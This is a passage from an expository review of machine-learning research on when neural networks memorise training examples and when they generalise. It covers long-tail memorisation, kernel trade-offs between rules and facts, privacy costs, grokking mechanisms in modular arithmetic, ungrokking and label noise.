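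When the researchers removed the training pictures in the CIFAR-100 pairs, overall test accuracy fell from 76.06 to 73.52 per cent. Nearly all of that loss came from the 888 test pictures, on which accuracy fell from 72.14 to 45.38 per cent. As the theory predicts, the memorised pictures had helped with their own lookalikes and very little else. The pairs with the greatest influence were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, so some of the measured benefit comes from how people collected the data, although more than 80 per cent of the pairs had less influence than these.

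Four architectures memorised largely the same CIFAR-100 pictures, especially when their accuracy was similar, so the data seem to determine much of what networks memorise. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, argue that memorising rare examples can help a model to handle combinations of their features, as well as examples that closely resemble them.

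Arpit and colleagues found that dropout kept networks from fitting random labels without reducing their accuracy on real ones. This seems to count against the claim that models must memorise to do well. Feldman replies that nearly all the regularised networks in that study still fitted the real labels almost perfectly in training but reached at most 78 per cent accuracy on test data, so they must have memorised many of the real labels.

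A more direct test is to suppress memorisation during training. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, gave every picture an extra random label and added an output layer to predict it from the network's internal features. They trained the rest of the network to make this prediction fail, which discourages features that identify individual pictures. At the best setting, test accuracy on ImageNet rose by 1.5 points to 68.5 per cent, but on CIFAR-100 even weak suppression lowered it. Becker and colleagues suggest that memorising helps when the data contain too few examples of each kind. CIFAR-100 has fewer pictures per class, but they also used a different type of network for it, so the comparison cannot show that the data caused the difference.

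### Grading a learner on rules and facts

Feldman's rare cases are worth memorising because similar cases turn up later. Some facts, though, are useful only when someone asks for them. Knowing the capital of France, for example, doesn't help a model name the capital of any other country. Farné and colleagues built their Rules-and-Facts model to study memorising isolated facts like this one.

In the model, inputs are random points in a d-dimensional space, and a fixed "teacher" vector defines a flat boundary through that space. With probability 1 − ε, an input's label is the side of the boundary it lies on. With probability ε, the label is a "fact", set by a coin toss. The learner must fit one predictor to n labelled inputs without knowing which labels are facts. The predictor's generalisation error is the share of new inputs that it labels differently from the teacher. Its memorisation error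 is the share of facts in the training data that it gets wrong.

Half the coin tosses agree with the rule by chance, so the training set looks exactly as if the teacher had labelled everything and someone had then flipped a share ε/2 of the labels. With ε = 0.2, that is ordinary label noise of 10 per cent. The only difference is that the learner is later tested on the facts, so two environments with identical training data can require different learners.

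### Why some kernels lose the facts

A perceptron cannot do well on both tests, but some much wider networks can. Farné and colleagues analysed networks whose first layer is random and fixed. As such a network gets wider, it can reach better combinations of errors on the two tests, and it approaches a kernel method. A kernel method compares a new input with every training input, using a similarity function K(ρ) called the kernel, and adds up the weighted results. The overlap ρ between two inputs is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

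For these data, only two properties of the kernel affect the errors: its slope at zero, a = K′(0), and the remainder, b = K(1) − K(0) − K′(0). The simplest kernel with these values is K(ρ) = aρ + bρ². In 10,000 dimensions, two unrelated inputs typically have an overlap of about ±0.01. If a and b are both 1, the linear term for such a pair is about 0.01 in size and the squared term about 0.0001, whereas both terms are 1 for an input compared with itself. The linear term lets each training example affect the answers to all other inputs, which is how the learner builds up the rule. The squared term affects almost only the answer to the example itself, so it can store a fact without disturbing other answers. A perceptron has b = 0, so it has no separate term for storing facts.

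The weight penalty λ interacts with b. When training minimises squared error, both limit how far the examples can bend the rule, and only their sum matters for new inputs. On the training examples they have opposite effects. The squared term stores whatever part of a label the rule does not fit, whereas the penalty leaves part of the label unfitted. Farné and colleagues' formula for the best penalty amounts to

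b + λ = a(π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1)

with λ set to zero if b alone is already too large.

When a tenth of the labels are facts, the right-hand side is about 0.94a. A kernel with b = 0.94a needs no penalty, so it reaches the lowest error that any of these kernels can achieve with squared-error training and also recalls every fact. If b is smaller, the learner needs a penalty to make up the difference, and that penalty prevents it from recalling some of the facts. If b is larger, the learner recalls every fact but learns the rule less well.

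This explains why two infinitely wide networks could differ so much. With ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, b is about 0.36a. With the S-shaped erf function, b is only about 0.09a, so nine-tenths of the restraint has to come from the penalty. In one setting with about 2.2 examples per dimension, the lowest possible generalisation error was 20.1 per cent. With the best penalty, the perceptron and both wide networks all reached 20.8 per cent, so testing them only on new inputs would have shown no difference between them.

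The best ratio of b to a rises from 0.94 when a tenth of the labels are facts to about 5.3 when half are, but it does not depend on the number of examples. A kernel chosen in advance therefore suits only one mixture of rules and facts. The training method also matters because, with the hinge loss, which is zero for examples classified correctly by a sufficient margin, no kernel achieves both perfect recall and the lowest available generalisation error.

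Squared-error training also learns the rule slowly. With plenty of data, quadrupling the number of examples only halves the generalisation error, while the best possible method would cut it to a quarter. This is true with any penalty, even when there are no facts to memorise, so memorising is not the cause. A perceptron trained with the hinge loss matches the faster rate when every label follows the rule, but Farné and colleagues conjecture from numerical results that any fixed share of facts slows it to the squared-error rate. They leave open whether any network can achieve the faster rate and still recall the facts.

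### Learned features ease the trade-off

Farné and colleagues then built a similar task from CIFAR-10. Cats were labelled +1 and dogs −1, which gave the learner a rule to find, while automobiles had random labels and served as the facts to memorise. With fixed kernels, the trade-off remained. The kernel that generalised best while fitting all the training data differed from the one that generalised best with a tuned penalty.

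In the next experiment, networks learned their own features from 6,144 pictures, including 1,228 of automobiles. The researchers trained each network without a penalty, froze everything except the output layer, and refitted that layer with penalties of different strengths. With random, untrained features, the output layer that did best on new pictures of cats and dogs got a substantial fraction of the automobile labels wrong. Learned features in a two-layer network improved both scores but did not completely remove the trade-off. In a four-layer network with about the same number of weights, the output layer that did best on new pictures of cats and dogs still got every automobile label right.

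Claim A is true of the perceptron, where fitting facts tilts the only boundary, but any harm to the rule was too small to detect in the four-layer network. That network had an easier task in two respects. It had to store only 1,228 yes-or-no labels, or 1,228 bits, which is very little for a modern network. Those labels were also all attached to automobiles, which look nothing like cats or dogs, whereas in the mathematical model nothing about an input shows whether its label is a fact. The experiment therefore shows that storing facts need not harm a rule when the network has room for both. It does not test a nearly full network, where limited capacity would have to matter. Farné and colleagues also caution that it does not show that depth alone is responsible for the difference.

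### Privacy, errors and what the tail contains

Memorising creates a privacy risk that test accuracy does not measure. Outsiders can sometimes work out from a model's answers whether a particular person's record was in its training set. The standard defence is differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the trained model and therefore limits memorisation. Feldman cites models that reached 98 per cent accuracy on MNIST and 82.7 per cent on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, when trained with differential privacy, compared with 99.2 and 92.8 per cent without it. Better methods may close some of the gap, but his theorem implies that part of it is unavoidable when data have a long tail.

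Limiting memorisation reduces accuracy more for small groups. Feldman's ten-class figures imply that if two equally varied groups supply 50,000 and 10,000 training examples, the smaller group loses more than twice as much accuracy.

The other objection is that a learner which stores rare cases will also store mistakes. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorisation, points out that many memorised examples have no significant effect on any test example, and that mislabelled examples look the same during training as useful rare ones. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns that memorising errors may reduce performance when noise is high, and questions whether the theory's simplified settings represent typical data sets. In the invented two-class example, the benefit of storing singletons shrinks as wrong labels become more common and disappears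 when half the labels are wrong.

Both objections have force, but how much depends on what the tail contains. Storing the only picture of a rare bird helps the model recognise the next bird of that species, while storing someone's home address exposes that person and usually helps with nothing else. The learner cannot use frequency to tell these cases apart, but the people who assemble the data can often identify them. They can delete private records, check unusual labels, and collect more examples of a rare group so that the model depends less on any one of them. Feldman also suggests adjusting the learner, with weaker penalties or looser privacy limits for the groups that lose most, if the gain in accuracy justifies their extra privacy risk.

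## Why does a network that has memorised its training set sometimes generalise much later?

A network that has memorised its training examples can still learn the rule behind them. In grokking, the network answers every training example correctly but fails on almost all new ones for thousands of steps before it learns to answer those too. The training data stay the same throughout, so something else must cause the change from memorising examples to using the rule.

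### Quick to fit, slow to generalise

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported the effect in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers on equations of the form a ∘ b = c, where ∘ is an operation such as addition or division modulo 97, or the combination of two reorderings of five objects. The networks received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. The researchers trained them on a random share of the possible equations and tested them on the rest.

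The best-known run in "Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets" trained a network on half of the 9,312 possible equations for division modulo 97. The network fitted nearly all of them within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved in the first 100,000 steps and came close to 100 per cent only after almost a million. The test loss, which also penalises confidence in wrong answers, rose from about step 100 to step 100,000. Stopping training when the test loss began to rise would have ended the run before the network learned the rule.

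Power and colleagues trained the network in this run without weight decay, and for ten times as long as usual, to show how late generalisation can begin. Long delays were typical only when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalise. With more data, training and test accuracy rose more or less together. For the reorderings, when the network had 25 to 30 per cent of the table, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent but hardly changed the time to fit the training set.

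The network failed to generalise on some operations. With x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it memorised its training equations but did not generalise within 100,000 steps, even when it trained on 95 per cent of the table.

### Adding by turning a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the sums modulo 113, with strong weight decay. It soon fitted the training sums, but its test accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set).

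The network added numbers by adding angles. If the numbers from 0 to p − 1 are equally spaced around a circle, like the hours on a clock, turning through the angle for a and then the angle for b leads to the position of a + b. Passing the starting point subtracts p. The network did this at several frequencies. At frequency k, each number is w = 360k/p degrees from the one before, so p steps go around the circle k times.

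The calculation has three steps. The network's first layer turns a and b into the cosines and sines of the angles wa and wb. The middle layers then multiply these and combine the products with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

Finally, the output layer gives each possible answer c a score, called a logit:

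cos w(a + b − c) = cos w(a + b) · cos wc + sin w(a + b) · sin wc

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns.

For example, 3 + 5 modulo 7 is 1. At frequency 1, each number is about 51.4 degrees from the next. The cosine and sine are −0.90 and 0.43 for the number 3, and −0.22 and −0.97 for the number 5. The first identity gives (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) = 0.62, and the second gives (0.43)(−0.22) + (−0.90)(−0.97) = 0.78. These are the cosine and sine of 51.4 degrees, the angle for the number 1. The table shows every possible answer's score at frequency 1, its score at frequency 2, and the sum of the two.

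| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

With either frequency alone, the right answer leads by only 0.38. The two frequencies give high scores to different wrong answers, so adding the scores increases the lead to 1.60. Combining frequencies matters more when the modulus is larger. Modulo 113, a single frequency would give two wrong answers a score of about 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

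A weighted sum of the five cosine waves accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the network's output scores. Nanda and colleagues also changed the network to check that it depended on these waves. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the loss, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70 per cent. They also replaced 433 of the 512 units in the middle layer with simple formulas, each using one frequency, and accuracy did not change. These results are much stronger evidence that the network had learned a rule than high test accuracy alone.

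### The rule forms before test accuracy rises

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues used two measurements to look for them in copies of the network saved earlier in training. The restricted loss is the network's loss when its output keeps only the five frequencies, so it falls as the rule improves. The excluded loss is the loss on the training set after removing those frequencies from the output. It stays low if the network relies on stored answers, which do not depend on a few particular frequencies.

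In the first 1,400 epochs, the excluded loss fell along with the training loss, so the network was fitting the sums without the five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues call this phase memorisation.

From epoch 1,400 to epoch 9,400, the training and test losses barely moved. But the excluded loss rose, which means the network was relying more and more on the rule to answer sums it had already memorised. The restricted loss and the total size of the weights began to fall. This phase is called circuit formation, where a circuit is a part of a network that carries out a particular calculation.

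The last phase, cleanup, ended at about epoch 14,000. During this phase the weights shrank sharply and the network lost most of the remaining table. Test accuracy jumped only then. The leftover table had probably been interfering with the answers to new sums, since its weights still affected the scores for sums it did not contain. To that extent, claim B was true of this network until weight decay removed the table. But the restricted loss also kept falling during cleanup, so the rule itself was still improving.

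Researchers usually derive these measurements from the finished network and then apply them to earlier stages of training, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks. Nanda and colleagues could therefore show afterwards that the rule had been forming gradually, but they had no general way to predict when a network would grok.

### Slowly shrinking weights

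Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay. The finished rule solves the task with smaller weights than the memorised table does, so once both fit the training sums, the penalty favours the rule. Their networks took longer to grok with weaker weight decay, and did not grok without some form of regularisation.

*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) gives a more general version of this explanation. Plotted against the norm of the weights, training loss typically looks like an L and test loss like a U. The network can fit its training set with weights of any size above a certain threshold, but it does well on new data only within a narrower range. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its training set long before its weights shrink into that range. Liu and colleagues used this explanation to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to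 eliminate it on arithmetic.

The explanation suggests a way to calculate the delay. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, propose

T_grok − T_mem = Θ((1/γ) · log(V_mem/V_post))

where T_mem and T_grok are the steps at which training and test accuracy pass 99 per cent, V_mem is the squared norm of the weights when the network has memorised its training set, and V_post is the squared norm after it has grokked. The rate at which the squared norm shrinks is γ, and Θ means that the formula holds up to a constant factor.

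The logarithm appears because weight decay removes a fixed fraction of each weight at every step. Once a network fits its training set, each step multiplies its weights by about 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. In the main experiments η was 0.001 and λ was 1, so each weight shrank by 0.1 per cent per step and the squared norm by about 0.2 per cent. For addition modulo 97, the squared norm fell from about 4,297 to 307, a factor of 14. At that rate, the fall would take about ln(14)/0.002, or 1,320 steps. The measured delay averaged 950 steps.

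That is close to the 1,322 steps in Truong and colleagues' table. They say their predictions use the shrinkage rate they measured, about 0.00145 per step, but that rate would give about 1,820 steps, nearly twice the measured delay.

The law was tested in 293 training runs. For addition modulo 97, ten networks were trained at each setting of the weight decay, λ. All 40 networks with λ between 0.1 and 1 grokked, after an average of 12,700 steps at 0.1 and 2,100 at 1. After allowing for differences in the norms, the law was accurate to within a factor of about 1.5 across this range.

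Other comparisons are less favourable. The first two rows of the table below use their measured norms, and the third assumes that the norms stay the same.

| Change in training | Increase in delay under the law | Measured increase |
|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 53 instead of 127 | 1.7 times | 3.6 times |
| Multiplication instead of addition, modulo 97 | 1.2 times | 3.5 times |
| Learning rate of 0.0001 instead of 0.002 | 20 times | 120 times (total time to grok) |

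The law correctly predicts the direction of each change but underestimates its size. Truong and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and measured delays across seven moduli, but a high correlation doesn't rule out such errors. They suggest that the learning rate may also alter the norms, which could account for part of the result in the last row. Even so, the delay seems to depend on more than how far the norm has to fall.

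The law also implies that, under weight decay, generalisation can be delayed only if the norm is larger at memorisation than after grokking. Truong and colleagues checked this on a task where each input has 20 to 40 bits and the label depends on whether an odd number of three particular bits are on. In these 15 runs, the norm was larger at the end than when the network first fitted the training set, and generalisation was not delayed, as the law requires.

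Very strong weight decay prevented most networks from grokking. Only three of ten grokked at λ = 2, and none did at λ = 5. None grokked at λ = 0.01 or below either, but those runs lasted only 15,000 steps. If the norms had the same ratio as at λ = 0.1, the law would predict a delay of about 100,000 steps at λ = 0.01, so the runs were too short to test the law there.

Luo, Gagné and colleagues (2026), in *A Stochastic-Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking*, add the effect of randomness in training. In their picture, the possible starting weights lie on a thin outer shell. Inside it is a shell of memorising solutions, and inside that a core of generalising ones. Weight decay pulls the network inwards, while the random choice of examples for each step makes its path irregular. For the Adam optimiser, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight, they estimate the number of steps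 between the two kinds of solution as

(s/ηλ) · log(ρ_M/ρ_G) + c₁/(bλ) + c₂/λ²

where ρ_M and ρ_G are the norms at the edges of the two regions and b is the number of examples used in each step. The first term closely resembles the norm-separation law, and the others correct for randomness. The values of s, c₁ and c₂ depend on the task.

Luo and colleagues tested the theory on addition modulo 127 and on reorderings of five objects, with ten runs at each setting. The measured times followed the predicted curves, but this is fairly weak evidence because the formula has several constants left to fit. The theory also makes a more distinctive prediction, that the norm at which a network first fits its training set falls and then rises as the learning rate increases, and this happened with large batches. Because the theory requires a small learning rate and large batches, only results under those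 conditions could refute it, such as a delay that did not shorten with stronger weight decay.

None of this explains the run that made grokking famous, because Power and colleagues trained that network without weight decay. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that such cases may need a separate explanation.

### Late features and unstable steps

One alternative explanation is that the network learns its features late. Training is called lazy when a wide network fits its data while its features barely change, and rich when the features do change. A lazy network behaves like the linear models that Hastie and colleagues analysed. If its random starting features don't suit the task, it does little more than memorise the training examples, and test accuracy improves only when the features change.

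Kumar and colleagues proposed this explanation and demonstrated it in a small regression network that grokked under plain gradient descent, without weight decay. Lyu and colleagues proved that some networks with large starting weights and weak weight decay go through a similar sequence. If the explanation is right, the delay should be shorter when the starting features already suit the task, or when the network changes its features faster.

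Nanda and colleagues' results partly fit this account, because the network's first layer became concentrated on a few frequencies mostly during cleanup. But grokking does not always require features to change, since Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, also found it in linear regression, whose features are fixed. They induced it on arithmetic data by adding input dimensions that carried spurious information, so changing the training environment can also delay generalisation. They suggest that grokking may occur in any model whose search for a solution depends on both error and complexity.

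The feature explanation also conflicts with an assumption behind the norm-separation law. Truong and colleagues' proof treats the network as nearly linear in its weights during the delay, as in lazy training. Their condition for this requires a width well above 2,000, but their networks had a width of 128. They argue that the approximation holds anyway because the norm shrank along an almost perfect exponential curve. However, a smooth fall in the total norm does not show that the features stayed fixed.

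Thilak and colleagues instead point to the optimiser. Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients. When a network fits its training set, the gradients become very small, but so does the number Adam divides by, so the steps can stay large and training can become unstable. Thilak and colleagues call these unstable episodes slingshots. According to Nanda and colleagues' summary of the proposal, slingshots may act as a hidden form of regularisation and produce grokking without weight decay.

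Instability could explain Power and colleagues' longest delay, because that run used Adam. If so, the delay should end around a burst of instability, and the same run should not grok if training is smooth. Instability cannot be the only cause of grokking, since Kumar and colleagues' network grokked without Adam. It is also not always sufficient, since Nanda and colleagues used a variant of Adam and their networks still needed some form of regularisation.

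### Plentiful solutions that are hard to reach

None of these explanations settles whether generalising solutions are rare. A network might take a long time to find one because there are few, or because training slows down before it reaches any of the many that exist. In *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue for the second possibility. They compare the network to glass, which forms when a liquid cools so fast that its particles get stuck before they can settle into a more stable arrangement. They tested whether the network gets stuck. The claim that generalising solutions greatly outnumber memorising ones comes from an earlier study led by Xiaotian Zhang, a co-author.

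Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to compute x² + y modulo 67 and averaged their results over 20 runs. The distance the weights moved in 20 epochs fell about a hundredfold in the first 100 epochs and kept falling. They also made copies of a network, disturbed each copy slightly and trained them separately. Copies made at the start of training drifted apart, while those made after 100 or 1,000 epochs stayed almost identical for a long time. After the network had memorised its training set, its weights followed a nearly straight path.

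These signs do not rule out the norm explanation, because steady weight decay would also move the weights slowly along a fairly straight path. A second experiment distinguishes better between the two explanations. Whenever a layer's path became too straight, Chan and colleagues picked about 2 per cent of that layer's weights at random and swapped their values in pairs. They undid the swap if it raised the training loss above its value at the start of training. Networks trained this way generalised after about 650 epochs, compared with about 3,000 for ordinary training with weight decay.

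Swapping two weights does not change the norm of the weights, and the networks with swaps had no weight decay. So the swaps themselves cannot have worked by shrinking the weights, although the norm could still have changed during the ordinary training steps between swaps.

Adding large random noise to the weights had a similar effect. Chan and colleagues conclude that disturbances help because they let the network explore. Noise can also favour some solutions over others. Power and colleagues had found that noise in training improved generalisation, and suggested that the noise leads the optimiser to solutions that still work when the weights change slightly. If a rule survives disturbance better than a memorised table does, the swaps may both help the network explore and act as another selection pressure in favour of the rule.

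Chan and colleagues' account would be wrong if generalising solutions turned out to be rarer than memorising ones, or if letting the network move more freely, without favouring either solution, did not shorten the delay before it generalises. They studied only one arithmetic task and do not know whether swapping would help in other settings.

### One data set, two solutions

Under each of the competing explanations, fitting the training set does not determine which solution a network ends up with. In Truong and colleagues' experiments on addition modulo 97, every network trained on half of the addition table. With a weight decay of 0.01, all ten networks fitted their training sums but had not generalised when training ended at 15,000 steps. With 0.1, all ten learned the rule, on average by step 12,700. Both groups had the same kind of data and near-perfect training accuracy, so the environment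 alone does not set the balance between memorising and generalising. Changing the weight decay or the length of training was enough to shift it.

Pressure towards small weights and further training can move a network from memorising to generalising only if the data contain a rule that the network can learn and that needs smaller weights than memorising the answers. Whether the rule needs smaller weights depends partly on how many examples the network would have to memorise and how many of them are wrong. In some settings, a network instead learns a general method first and, with more training, replaces it with memorised answers.

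## How do the amount of data and the noise in it decide whether a network finds the rule?

Researchers can test how the data affect whether a network memorises or generalises by changing the training set and keeping the network the same. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) did this in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* by varying the number of examples.

### Output per unit of weight

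Even after a network gets every training example right, its training loss keeps falling as the gap between the right answer's logit and the others grows. Larger weights give larger logits, so the loss pushes the weights up while weight decay pushes them down. Varma and colleagues define a circuit's efficiency as the size of the logits it produces for a given weight norm. If two circuits both fit the training examples, training can lower the total loss by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other.

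As examples are added, a table of them takes more bits, but a rule does not. Similarly, a memorising circuit should need more weight to produce the same logits, while a circuit that applies the rule should stay equally efficient. The memorising circuit is probably more efficient with a handful of examples, and the rule-applying circuit with thousands. The critical dataset size is the size at which the two are equally efficient.

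Varma and colleagues measured the efficiency of memorising and of using the rule separately, in one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 113. They got networks that only memorised by training on random labels, and networks that only used the rule by training on large sets and checking that more than 95 per cent of the output came from the angle-adding method. For the same logits, the memorising networks needed a larger norm when they had more examples, but the rule-using networks did not. Efficiency varied a good deal between random starts, and some memorising networks were more efficient than some that used the rule.

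A simplified model shows how training divides the work between the two circuits. Let g and m be the strength of the rule's output and the table's output on the training examples. If the circuits use separate weights, the squared norm of the whole network is

P_G² · g^(2/κ) + P_M² · m^(2/κ)

where P_G and P_M are the norms that each circuit needs for one unit of output, and doubling a circuit's weights multiplies its output by 2^κ. When κ is below 2, the cheapest way to reach a given total output is a mixture:

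g/m = (P_M/P_G)^(2κ/(2 − κ))

In one simulation, the table needed twice the norm that the rule did and κ was 1.2, so the exponent is 3 and the rule is eight times as strong as the table. When κ is above 2, the loss is lowest when the network uses only the more efficient circuit. The ratio does not depend on the strength of weight decay, so the critical dataset size should not either, provided there is some weight decay.

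In the simulation, grokking (a delayed fall in test loss) appeared only when the circuit that learned the rule was both more efficient and slower to learn than the circuit that memorised. When the rule circuit was more efficient but both learned at equal speed, test loss fell together with training loss. When the rule circuit was less efficient, test loss never fell.

### Taking examples away

If this account is right, a network that has learned the rule should lose it after further training on too few examples, even though the rule still fits all of them. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained networks on all 12,769 sums modulo 113, then continued training them on subsets of seven sizes, from 390 to 1,494 sums, with ten runs at each size. Training accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. Test accuracy was high with the larger subsets but fell to near zero with the smaller ones,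 and the change happened over a narrow range of sizes.

The strength of weight decay made almost no difference to the final accuracy. In Truong and colleagues' networks it changed how long grokking took, so in arithmetic with correct labels it seems to affect how fast a network changes more than whether it ends up generalising or memorising. Networks also ungrokked on several other arithmetic and reordering tasks, and for most of these tasks the dataset size at which this happened did not depend on weight decay.

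Networks often forget an old task when they train on a new one, but here the researchers only removed examples. Ungrokking is therefore strong evidence against claim C, that a learner's preference for table or rule is the same whatever the data. The architecture and optimiser stayed the same, both solutions fitted every subset, and the number of examples decided which one the network kept.

The second prediction was that near the critical training-set size, where the two circuits are about equally efficient, a network might settle on either one or on a mixture that gets only some new sums right. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, and at least six clearly ended with partial generalisation. One reached a test accuracy of 83 per cent. Another network, trained on 1,532 sums, stayed near 55 per cent for about ten million epochs before it got everything right.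 Varma and colleagues suspect that many of the partial cases would also have reached full accuracy with more training, so this evidence is weaker than that from ungrokking.

The critical dataset size also depends on what the network has already learned. A network that started from random weights reached about 70 per cent test accuracy with around 2,000 examples, while networks that already had the rule kept about 70 per cent with 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size an oversimplified concept. They also acknowledge that their explanation relies on weight decay, although some networks grok without it.

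### Keeping the rule and the wrong answers

Varma and colleagues compare two solutions that fit the training set equally well. But if some training answers are wrong, the rule alone no longer fits, and a network must either store the wrong answers or give answers that don't match them. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer networks on half of the sums modulo 97, with 35 per cent of the training answers (about 1,600) replaced by random ones. The result depended on weight decay.

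| Weight decay | Corrupted training sums | New sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives the random answers | Nearly all right |
| 5 | Gives some of the random answers | Nearly all right |
| 15 | Gives the true sums | Nearly all right |
| 20 | At chance | At chance |

In the third row, the network did better on new sums than on its own training set, where it scored about 65 per cent. It gave the right answers to the corrupted sums, which counted as errors because their training labels were wrong. With regularisation, networks first fitted the whole training set and learned the rule, and only later dropped the wrong answers. In the last row, the network also learned the rule, but the regularisation penalty then shrank its weights until it could not answer any sums.

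When some labels are wrong, the strength of weight decay matters because storing the exceptions lowers the training error but requires extra weight. If weight decay is strong enough, the penalty on that extra weight is larger than the loss from getting the exceptions wrong. In ungrokking, the penalty only has to make one of two solutions preferable when both already fit all the training data.

The rule and the exceptions occupied largely separate hidden units. A unit that helps to add angles has weights that rise and fall regularly from one number to the next, like a wave. Doshi and colleagues scored each unit by how far its weights concentrate on one frequency. If a₁, a₂, … are the strengths of the frequencies in a set of weights, the score is

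(a₁⁴ + a₂⁴ + …) / (a₁² + a₂² + …)²

The score is 1 for a single frequency and 1/97 for an even spread over 97 frequencies. Units were then removed one at a time from the network trained without weight decay. When the lowest-scoring units were removed first, the network stopped giving the wrong answers it had memorised but still got new sums right. When the highest-scoring units were removed first, it failed on new sums but still gave the memorised wrong answers.

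Storing 1,600 wrong answers therefore did almost no harm to this network's accuracy on new sums, contrary to claim B. Doshi and colleagues tried 17 training-set sizes with 19 levels of noise and found that networks with more data could learn the rule despite a larger share of wrong answers, because they also had more right ones. With very little data or very high noise, networks memorised everything and did no better than chance on new sums. All these networks minimised squared error. Networks that used cross-entropy, the more usual loss for classification, needed much more regularisation to cope with the same noise.

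### A rule hidden by its exceptions

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer ReLU networks with cross-entropy on half of the sums modulo 113 and raised the label noise to 80 per cent. Even so, the data contain evidence of the rule, because each wrong label is equally likely to be any of the 112 other numbers. The true sum is therefore about 28 times as common in the labels as a sum that is off by any particular amount.

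With this much noise, the networks did poorly on new sums. When Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each hidden unit's weights and discarded the rest, the networks got nearly all new sums right. The discarded part mainly reproduced the wrong labels. The networks had learned the rule, but the memorised wrong labels outweighed it in the output. Claim B therefore holds for the answers these networks gave, but not for what they had learned.

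The filter could have supplied the single frequencies that adding angles requires, but it does not adjust the offsets of the waves. The calculation works only if these offsets match across a unit's weights for the first number, the second number and the answer. Liu and Lu found that they matched in a network trained with 30 per cent noise, which suggests that the network had learned at least part of the rule itself. A more serious limitation is that using the filter requires knowing what form the rule takes. When Liu and Lu instead selected whole units, as Doshi and colleagues had, accuracy improved much less. Therefore, much of the rule and many of the exceptions share the same units in Liu and Lu's networks.

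Beyond the interpolation threshold, noise harmed wider networks less, matching the second descent that other researchers found with images. Unexpectedly, Liu and Lu's networks fitted the wrong labels slightly earlier than the right ones, whereas Arpit and colleagues' image networks had learned real patterns before random labels. Liu and Lu saw a similar order on MNIST, and suggest that a wrongly labelled example can affect the weights more than a correctly labelled one when each step uses the whole training set. The order in which a network learns patterns and noise may therefore depend on the training procedure as well as the data.

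### Facts to combine

Unlike modular addition, many rules apply to facts that the network must memorise first. Suppose Anna's mother is Beth and Beth works at a bank. From these two atomic facts follows an inferred fact, that Anna's mother works at a bank. A network could store the inferred fact separately or work it out from the atomic facts.

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) studied transformers trained on mixtures of atomic and inferred facts. The models learned to combine facts without writing out the steps, but did so reliably only after training far past overfitting. The ratio of inferred to atomic facts mattered more than the total number of facts. According to the summary in *Grokking in the Wild* (2025), GPT-2-style transformers generalise slowly at a ratio of about 3.6 and faster at ratios of up to 18.

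A rough count suggests why the ratio of inferred to atomic facts could matter more than the amount of data. With A atomic facts and r inferred facts for each, a complete table has A(1 + r) entries. The rule avoids storing the inferred facts, but the network may have to store the atomic ones in a form that takes more space so that it can use them in a further step. If each atomic fact then takes as much space as k table entries, the rule needs space for kA entries plus a fixed amount for the combining step. Once A is large, the fixed amount hardly matters, and the rule takes less space than the table whenever r is greater than k − 1. Adding only inferred facts raises r and so favours the rule, while adding both kinds in the same proportion leaves r unchanged.

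### Which solution comes first

Efficiency helps determine which solution a network ends up with, but a network can find the rule without going through a memorising phase. Song and Ye tried to use a network's size to predict when this happens. They trained small transformers on half of the table for division modulo a prime number p and recorded how many epochs each took to get 99 per cent of the unseen divisions right. They then recorded how long networks of the same size took to memorise an equally large set of random labels.

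Averages from ten primes between 97 and 139 roughly followed two formulas:

epochs to generalise ≈ 8.02 × 10⁸ · p^(−0.452) · P^(−1.11)

epochs to memorise ≈ 2.94 · e^(15.5f)

P is the number of weights, and f is the fraction of the network's capacity that the table would fill. For p = 113, a network with 200,000 weights should take about 124 epochs to generalise and 212 to memorise, so it should learn the rule without a delay, even though it has room for more than three copies of the table. A network with 400,000 weights should take about 57 epochs to generalise and 25 to memorise, so it should memorise first and grok later.

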